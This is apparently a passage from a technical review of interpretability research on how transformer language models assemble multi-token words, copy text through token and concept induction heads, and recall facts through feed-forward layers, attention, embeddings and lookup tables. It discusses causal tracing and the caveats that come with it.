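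In longer words, the middle tokens pass information along. Each middle position of a five-token word matters for two or three layers, and this window moves about one layer deeper with each position. Putting states from the failed run into all the middle positions lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Longer words need only a few more layers. The last token's state closes 80% of the gap by Layer 2 in two-token words, Layer 5 in three-token words and Layer 6 in six-token words. Some newer designs use lookup tables for short token sequences to do part of this work.

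### Twelve models, and an analysis from weights alone

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages, attention and then feed-forward, in all twelve models they tested. The depth varied from about the first 6% of the layers to the first 30%. The last two columns of the table below give the layer by which the last token's state closes 80% of the gap.

| Model | Positional encoding | Blocks | Two tokens | Four tokens |
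|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 24 | 7 | 11 |
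| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Models use positional encoding to represent the order of their tokens. Models with learned encodings add a trained vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys so that their comparison depends on how far apart the two tokens are. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to that distance. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can identify the preceding token immediately with rotary encoding, whereas a model with learned encodings must first compute which position is the preceding one.

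The table fits this explanation. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the slowest model is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, which is fast. GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer and training text, yet GPT-J needs one layer and GPT-Neo needs five. But Busigin and Pinter call their explanation untested, and no one has trained the same model twice with different encodings to check it.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the process without running a model at all. They studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, whose input at position i is

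x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i

where e_i is the token's embedding, p_i the learned vector for the position, and σ_i the divisor from normalization. Once the constant parts of the normalization have gone into the weights, the score that a head gives to position j is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b · x_j

with a matrix W_QK and a vector b that belong to the head. Inserting the first formula into the second splits the score into six terms. One of them, e_iᵀ W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j), compares the two tokens' embeddings, so one can rank the whole vocabulary by it from the weights. For the token "iens", head 7 ranks " sap" first and "Al" second out of 50,257 tokens, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". Two other terms depend on the positions, and together they favour nearby tokens.

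Kamoda and colleagues scored each head by how well this ranking puts tokens that often come before the current one above the rest. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen token from the first group ranks above a randomly chosen token from the second, so guessing gives 0.5. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1 scored 0.40 because it mostly matches a token with itself.

We can read from the weights which tokens a head favours, but not how much the word depends on that head. Busigin and Pinter found that in GPT-2 Large and XL, the last token's state after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. If GPT-2 Small works similarly, the affinity between "sap" and "iens" is only the start of a longer process. Kamoda and colleagues also leave open how the model switches the mechanism off for words that are already whole.

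### Predicting which words fail

If the early layers decide whether a split word comes together, their states should show whether it has. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a single direction:

d = (μ_s − μ_f) / ‖μ_s − μ_f‖

Here μ_s and μ_f are the average hidden states of successful and failed splits, taken at the last token at the depth where patching closes 80% of the gap. A word's score is its component along d. In Llama-2-7b, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted to isolated words still reached 0.91 on unseen words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 without context and from 0.86 to 0.99 with it.

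These figures come only from clear cases. "Successful" and "failed" mean the top and bottom fifth by canonicity, and the test leaves out the 60% in between, which a filter for real text would also have to judge. More importantly, the method needs the intact word as a reference, so every word in the study has its own token. It can't test names and technical terms that the tokenizer always splits, for which detokenization matters most. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, but with a method that shows only whether the model can repeat them.

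Models can assemble words even from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split into individual characters. They counted a word's normal token as recovered if it was among the top five readings at any character. At the best layer, the models recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens. Recovery fell when the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same word in the first five layers.

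Recovering a word late seems to help little. On one set of easy science questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of tokens but lost 36 points of accuracy compared with normal text, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% and lost only 2 points. Only about a quarter of the tokens were readable in Llama's early layers. Removing the corresponding directions from those layers onward lowered accuracy a great deal, but starting the removal after most tokens had become readable had little effect.

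### Two routes for copying text

If the last token's state represents the whole word and little about its pieces, it is a poor source for exact spelling. Yet models can copy text letter for letter, including nonsense. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) explains this with two sets of attention heads. Token induction heads, which earlier research had described, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of the whole next word.

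Token heads and concept heads attend to different positions. Suppose Llama-2-7b is repeating a phrase and is about to write "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Its token heads attend to "window" in the earlier occurrence, which is the next token to write, while its concept heads attend to "ane", where the early layers have combined the word's tokens.

To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues used prompts that repeat a random sequence followed by a multi-token name such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They inserted one head's output from the intact prompt into this version, at the position just before the name, and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that raises the probability of a token two steps ahead presumably carries the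 whole word, not just the next token. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

The effect of any single head is small. In Llama-2-7b, the highest concept score corresponds to a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point. But heads with high scores on one measure did not tend to have high scores on the other in any of the four models. Heads also raised the second token of a name at least three times as much as the second of two random tokens, which is evidence against the idea that concept heads simply copy lists of tokens.

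The effects become clear when many heads are missing. Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists of ten words, each followed by a matching list to complete, and replaced the output of the top-scoring heads with its average over unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into English | falls | largely unaffected |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | falls | largely unaffected |
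| Copying nonsense tokens | largely unaffected | fails |
| Copying English words | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |

Each set of heads matters for tasks the model can still do without the other, so the result can't come from one set simply being more important. The model can still copy English words with either set disabled, because the other set can copy them. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a form of dyslexia in which a patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

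The separation is less clean in the two other models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also impaired the copying of nonsense, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9b also impaired translation and synonyms. Pythia was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues speculate that its two routes may not yet have fully separated.

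Disabling heads can't show what they carry, because a translation can fail for other reasons. Disabling the function vector heads, which carry information about the task, also ruins translation. Feucht and colleagues therefore took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the meaning had changed but the output language had not. When they instead moved the function vector heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. This effect depends on the languages, as it did not appear between the Spanish–Italian and Japanese–Chinese prompts.

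### Arithmetic with meanings and with spellings

The weights of these heads can also separate meaning from form in a hidden state. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, add up the W_OV matrices, which determine what each head passes on, for the 80 highest-scoring concept heads of Llama-2-7b:

L_concept = Σ W_OV

Multiplying a hidden state by L_concept gives what the concept heads together would extract from it. L_token is the same sum over the top 80 token heads.

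They tested both matrices on a classic kind of word puzzle. If the step from Greece to Athens is the same as the step from China to Beijing, then Athens − Greece + China should land on Beijing. To obtain a vector for each word, they ran the model on a short phrase such as "She travelled to Athens" and took the last token's state at a chosen layer. They multiplied each state by L, did the sum, and checked which word's vector was nearest. An invented example with three coordinates shows why the multiplication can help:

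| | Country | Capital | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 4 | 2 | 8 |

With all three coordinates, the result is closer to China (about 4.5 away) than to Beijing (8 away), so the answer is wrong. Without the spelling coordinate, the result matches Beijing exactly. In Llama-2-7b, arithmetic on the raw hidden states found the right word in 47% of cases, compared with 80% when using L_concept. For capital cities, this was as accurate as prompting the model with five worked examples.

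L_token does better where the puzzle concerns the form of a word, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns work with either matrix, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling, while verb forms such as "searches" work only with L_token. On adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the sum over all the model's heads does at least as well as either matrix. Opposites fail because "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible". Even on some simple tasks, such as present participles, accuracy is lower than one might expect, and the wrong answer is often one of the words in the puzzle.

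Calling the results a concept subspace and a token subspace is a slight idealization, because a sum of 80 such matrices doesn't set any direction exactly to zero, whereas the invented example does this with spelling. But accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 singular directions of L (not those of the output projection). They also chose the nearest word only from the words in each task, so the 80% figure doesn't show that the sum would find "Beijing" among the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

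All of the arithmetic results come from Llama-2-7b. They show that meaning and spelling can occupy largely separate directions in a model, but not that this is usual, and the 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for other models. Llama-3-8b is the most likely to behave similarly, since its two sets of heads also separate fairly well. The sets overlap more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, so matrices built from those heads might mix meaning with spelling. Because Feucht and colleagues did not insert the computed vectors back into a running model, the Athens result shows how the vectors are arranged, but not whether Llama-2-7b uses that arrangement when it names a capital.

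## Where facts are recalled: feed-forward memories and causal tracing

The early layers of a transformer combine the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" into one vector at the name's last token. A later step has to turn that vector into "Paris". Researchers first looked for this step in the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's non-embedding weights.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

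Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the layer's two matrices as a list of pairs. Row i of the input matrix W_in is a key k_i, and column i of the output matrix W_out is the matching value v_i. With the nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the layer computes

FF(x) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = max(0, x · k_i)

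Suppose a layer has three key-value pairs, and the inner products of x with the keys are 2, −1 and 0.5. ReLU turns these into the coefficients 2, 0 and 0.5, so the layer adds 2v_1 + 0.5v_3 to the residual stream. Older memory networks used nearly the same formula, but with a softmax that made the coefficients add up to 1. Feed-forward layers have no such limit, so many memories can contribute strongly at once.

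To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues drew 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key they drew, they computed its coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of a key's 25 prefixes.

| Layer | What the sentence beginnings share |
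|---|---|
| 1 | They end in "substitutes" |
| 6 | They concern the military and end in "base" or "bases" |
| 13 | They end in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7" |
| 16 | They are about television shows |

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns mostly concerned wording, often just the last word. Patterns of meaning became more common from layer 10. Deleting the last word of a sentence beginning also changed the coefficients less in the upper layers than in the lower ones. But the patterns are based on only the 25 strongest examples for each key, out of millions, and a key may also contribute to many texts that don't fit its pattern.

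Geva and colleagues applied the output projection to each value v_i and compared the resulting top token with the word that followed the corresponding key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the share of matches rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for guessing. In one clear case, a value in layer 15 has "each" as its top token, and 34 of its key's 50 strongest examples continue with "each", as in "when bees and wasps resemble each". The lack of matches in lower layers is weak evidence that those values don't help predict the next word, because the logit lens is unreliable there.

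A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any single memory. The experiment shows that keys detect phrases and topics, but not that a single key and value store a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find the states that carry a fact. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

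In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and left the other words alone. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, enough to make the subject hard to recognize. In the restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but replaced one hidden state, at one position and layer, with its value from the clean run. The later layers then ran as usual, with the rest of the corruption still in place.

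The indirect effect of a state is the probability that it brings back:

indirect effect = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

The total effect, P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle), measures how much probability the corruption removed and so how much there was to restore. Meng and colleagues averaged the clean and corrupted probabilities of the right answer over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The averages were 27.0% and 8.5%, and the total effect, calculated before rounding, was 18.6 percentage points.

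| Restored at the last subject token | Peak average indirect effect |
|---|---|
| One hidden state (layer 15) | 8.7 points |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 1.6 points |

Restoring a single vector at "Needle", less than a third of the way through the network, recovered almost half of the lost probability. States at the last position of the prompt also had strong effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from that position.

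The hidden state at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so restoring it doesn't show which component is responsible for the effect. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. The feed-forward effect was largest when the ten layers were centred on layer 17, but it can't be attributed to that layer alone.

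To test what happens after a restored state enters the network, Meng and colleagues put a clean state into the corrupted run but froze the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. The low-layer states evidently work because feed-forward layers in the middle of the network process them further. Freezing attention outputs instead caused no similar loss.

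From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recognize the subject and add its properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They treat the full list of neuron activations as the key, whereas Geva and colleagues had assigned one key to each neuron. Their rank-one edits are based on this interpretation. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, the exact layer of the peak matters less.

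An earlier subject token sometimes has a stronger effect than the last one. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the strongest effect came from "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", from "Mitsubishi". The larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX showed much the same pattern as GPT-2 XL, but attention in the first layers contributed more visibly. Some of that attention may be combining the tokens of the name, which Busigin and Pinter found happens very early in GPT-J.

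### How noise, metric and window change the peak

The result depends on how the input is corrupted. Meng and colleagues found that noise of only one standard deviation produced a total effect too small to study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that even slightly less noise than they used can let the model recover the right answer. The early peak still appeared when Meng and colleagues drew the noise from different distributions and when they corrupted the word after the subject, so the last subject token doesn't stand out merely because it is the last corrupted one.

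Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

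Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove the subject. It may also disrupt the model in other ways, because the model never saw such inputs in training. They found signs of this in GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Some heads copy the right name, "Mary", and normally give it an attention weight of 0.58, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide these heads repaired the prediction fully after a replacement, but only about half of the way after noise.

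The two methods also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves the model with a famous building in a European capital, so components that only detect a landmark behave the same in both runs and show no effect. Noise removes that information too, and restoring it can make "Paris" more likely. The higher peak under noise may therefore reflect general knowledge about the subject as well as the particular fact. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave sharper results than noise.

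The choice of metric affects which token seems important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When researchers corrupt the input with noise and measure effects by logit difference, the middle subject tokens together matter more than the last one. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token is therefore strongest when researchers measure probability, as Meng and colleagues did.

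Restoring several layers at once raises the peak further. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 feed-forward layers and compared each effect with the sum of the same layers' separate effects. The peak from joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak from the sums, while restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. Softmax can explain part of the gap. For example, if an answer has a probability of 8.5% and two layers each raise its logit by 1 while the other logits stay the same, restoring either layer brings the probability to about 20%, a gain of 12 points. Restoring both brings it to about 41%, a gain of 32 points. But windows typically inflated the peak even when the effect was measured in logit differences, so softmax can't be the only cause. When only one layer is restored, corrupted neighbouring layers may also undo the repair.

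### Three steps from subject to answer

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information travels between these states. They used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject ("Beats Music") and the relation ("is owned by") both help the model predict "Apple".

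Their main tool, attention knockout, sets the attention score between two positions to minus infinity, so that the weight after softmax is zero. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject across nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject does.

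The model also adds related information to the subject's representation. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject token and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". On average, the share rose to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's input embeddings. Setting the feed-forward outputs of ten successive early layers to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the role that Meng and colleagues gave to feed-forward layers, but places much of their contribution in earlier layers. Because the measure counts any related word, it shows that the representation gains information about the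 subject, but not that it contains the answer to a particular question.

In the third step, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the facts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. Feed-forward layers did this for 31.3% of facts. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads do more than copy that state's top token. Some heads map subjects to answers through their weights alone. Geva and colleagues multiplied subject embeddings by each head's W_OV matrix and scored the result against the token embeddings. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the top ten tokens for at least one head. Attention weights therefore seem to store some of the associations too.

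Extraction doesn't depend entirely on the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject in every layer, an attention layer still produced the model's original answer for 30.2% of the facts. The "relation heads" described in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) are a likely explanation. These heads read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, whatever the subject is. After "is in the city of", such a head would favour city names in general. The answer then comes from adding this to evidence about the subject, as well as from a query that picks one property out of the subject's state. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

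*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both main sites in newer models. All the language models it tested showed early effects at the entity's tokens and later effects at the last token, and both sites involved attention and feed-forward layers. In LLaVA models, which add image input to a language model, only the later site was active, so the same language model can recall facts differently depending on whether the entity appears in text or in an image.

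### Do Qwen models recall facts through attention?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models are Qwen or LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. Choe and colleagues used 100 facts that the models completed correctly and examined the last subject token.

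They first used Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise and then restoring clean outputs. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects were largest for early feed-forward layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had notably large effects.

Their knockout experiment set either the attention or the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to zero in five successive layers, and repeated this for every starting layer. After each knockout, they counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. A token counted as related if its cosine similarity to some word in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, computed with a separate language model, was at least 0.7, so synonyms counted as well as exact matches.

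| Family | Early layers whose knockout clearly lowered the count | Exceptions and mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Feed-forward in most models | Restoration also implicated attention in GPT-2 Large |
| LLaMA | Feed-forward in 3.2-1B and 3.1-8B | Attention in 3.2-3B |
| Qwen2.5 | Attention in most models | Restoration implicated both across the family |
| DeepSeek, from LLaMA | Feed-forward in the 8B model | None |
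| DeepSeek, from Qwen | Attention in the 1.5B model, both in the 14B model | Inconsistent in the 7B model |

The DeepSeek models largely resemble the models they were built from, so the difference probably arises before the additional training. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the feed-forward layers, the number of heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary size, but none of these explains the difference. For example, LLaMA-3.1-8B and the Qwen models use the same type of attention but give different results.

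A third test seems to contradict the other two. Choe and colleagues restored a clean state while freezing the output of the most influential attention or feed-forward layer at its corrupted value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, freezing the attention layer reduced the restored effect by only 8%, while freezing the feed-forward layer reduced it by 84%. They argue that information can bypass a frozen attention layer, and they trust the knockout more.

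The design of the freezing test suggests another reason. Only one state is clean, and any earlier subject tokens remain corrupted, so attention at the last subject token can bring only damaged information from them. Freezing that attention therefore changes little, whatever its role in a normal run. The attention test that Meng and colleagues ran has the same limit. The 84% loss still shows that Qwen2.5-1.5B also needs its feed-forward layers.

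Choe and colleagues used 100 prompts with single-token subjects to test whether early attention matters in Qwen models only because it assembles names from their tokens. The Qwen and DeepSeek models they retested still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models, so assembling names can't explain the whole difference. They repeated only the restoration test, not the knockout. The results show that early attention contributes much more to recall in most Qwen2.5 models than the work on GPT-2 would suggest. The results don't show that facts are stored in the attention weights, because a knockout also removes information that attention passes to the feed-forward layers.

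### One fact, several layers

Even within one model, the peak can move when the wording changes. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, introduced a graphical tool for locating and editing facts, and used it to trace rewordings in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
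| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

These are case studies, and Benz and colleagues don't present them as statistics. Two of the prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", but one peaks at layer 16 and the other at layer 20. A token can't attend to later words, so in the clean runs every layer computes the same thing at "Tower" in both prompts. If the peaks lie at that token, as they usually do, the difference must come from how the model uses the information at later tokens or from the random noise, not from the model looking up the fact in different layers at "Tower".

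Average peaks are steadier than peaks for single prompts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models and found that the average peak stayed at the same token and layer whether the models were more or less confident of the facts. Benz and colleagues also saw their traces converge on one region of the network. Causal tracing can therefore support a claim about a range of layers, but the peak for a single prompt is poor evidence that the fact is in that layer.

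Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer from which they could freeze the entity's hidden states and still get the answer "German". This layer averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen3. They then skipped as many of the earlier layers as possible, filling the gaps with states from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates.

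Almost all facts needed several layers. Counting the embedding as a step, the average path had 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen3, and 33% of paths in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen3 skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, it found a different path to the same answer in 80% of cases in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen3. These alternative paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen3. It is unclear whether the models use them in normal runs. But they show that a model can do without a layer it normally uses, so a single layer's importance depends on what the other layers do.

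Some newer models divide each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer's effect comes from one expert. They restored outputs at the last position of the prompt, not at the subject, and measured the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, restoring one frequently used expert in layer 44 had about half the effect of restoring the whole layer. In Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, restoring the expert they selected in layer 19 had less effect than restoring the other active expert. Restoring the active pair had more effect than restoring other pairs, so in that model the effect came from a combination of experts.

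## Facts kept in embeddings and lookup tables

A feed-forward layer that works as a key-value memory needs more neurons as the number of facts grows. A transformer can also store facts in its input embedding table, which already has a row for every token. Experiments on small models show that training can put facts into these rows, leaving the feed-forward layer with the simpler task of selecting the right fact. Several large models released in 2026 add much larger tables, indexed by short sequences of tokens.

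### An embedding as a sum of attributes

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, consider a model that must learn R facts about each of N subjects, such as a person's birthplace and occupation. The prompt consists of a subject token and a relation token. Earlier theoretical work gave the subjects fixed random embeddings, which contain no information about the facts, so the attention or feed-forward weights had to store all N × R of them. Ravfogel and colleagues let the embeddings vary too. They prove that a one-layer transformer can then recall every fact with an embedding dimension of

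d = 6R log N + 1

or d = O(R log N) for short, meaning that d grows in proportion to R log N. The width of the feed-forward network also has to grow only at this rate.

In their construction, every attribute has a short code, and a subject's embedding has one block per relation, which holds the code of the right answer. As a small example, let the codes be London (1, −1), Paris (1, 1), physicist (−1, −1) and painter (−1, 1). If Ada is a physicist born in London, her embedding is the sum of two attribute vectors:

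Ada = (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, −1) = (1, −1, −1, −1)

For a question about her birthplace, the feed-forward layer has to pass on the first block and suppress the second. Two ReLU neurons per coordinate are enough. Let g be 1 in the block that belongs to the relation and 0 elsewhere. For a coordinate x equal to 1 or −1, the expression

max(0, x − 2(1 − g)) − max(0, −x − 2(1 − g))

equals x when g is 1 and 0 when g is 0. The output is therefore (1, −1). Its inner product is 2 with the code for London, 0 with those for Paris and physicist, and −2 with the code for painter, so London wins. Nothing in these neurons concerns Ada, and they would work equally well for any other person.

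The logarithm appears because each extra coordinate doubles the number of possible codes. Going from a thousand subjects to a million about doubles d. The facts still take up space, because the table has N rows of d numbers each. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the model has about as many parameters in total as one that stores the facts in its other weights. The advantage is that the model reads only one row of the table per token, whereas an ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its weights for every token.

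### New facts with a frozen feed-forward layer

The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with randomly assigned answers. Models with trainable embeddings could memorize everything with 128 dimensions, while those with embeddings frozen at random values needed at least 512 for 16 relations. The trained embeddings also had the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects recovered the attributes of the others almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the frozen embeddings.

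The most direct test of the selector idea replaced the facts after training. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the model, drew new random answers for every subject, and used the fitted linear maps to compute embeddings that encoded these answers. The model then recalled the new facts with substantial accuracy. A feed-forward layer that had memorized the old pairs of subjects and answers couldn't have done this. The test is weaker evidence of how a model might acquire new facts by itself, because the researchers calculated the embeddings.

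The errors of models with too few dimensions are consistent with this. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of errors gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. Guessing would do this in 0.37% of cases. When models with frozen embeddings reached a similar accuracy, 39% of their errors were of this kind, compared with 84%.

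Questions with several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are harder to answer. The constructions that answer all k steps at once have either a feed-forward width that grows with N × R or an embedding dimension that grows with Rᵏ. If the model first writes down the wife's name, that name becomes a new token with its own embedding. The model then looks up one fact at a time, so the embedding dimension needs to be only O(R log N + k).

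Random facts suit the theory because they cannot be compressed, but they lack many features of real facts. For instance, a person's birthplace is a good clue to their native language, and many names span several tokens, so these names have no row of their own in the input table.

In preliminary tests on five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe for each relation to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the hidden state at the subject's last token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 if the right token ranks first in the whole vocabulary, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the right token ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with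 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

These probes worked best roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the network. For people, the score at the input was only 0.44. Much of the structure therefore arises inside the model, where earlier feed-forward and attention layers may have added the attributes from their own weights. The results support the idea that a subject's hidden state comes to contain many attributes in linear form, but they don't show that the facts are stored in the input table. The experiments also included no interventions, so they don't show whether later layers in these models act as selectors.

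### Engram: a table indexed by token sequences

A lookup table indexed by token sequences can have entries for names that span several tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (January 2026) introduced such a table, Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. It was developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. They argue that ordinary transformers waste early layers on detokenization, rebuilding familiar names from their tokens every time they appear.

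Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it then forms suffix N-grams, which are the sequences of N tokens that end there. If each word in "Alexander the Great" is one token, the suffix N-grams of lengths two and three at "Great" are "the Great" and "Alexander the Great".

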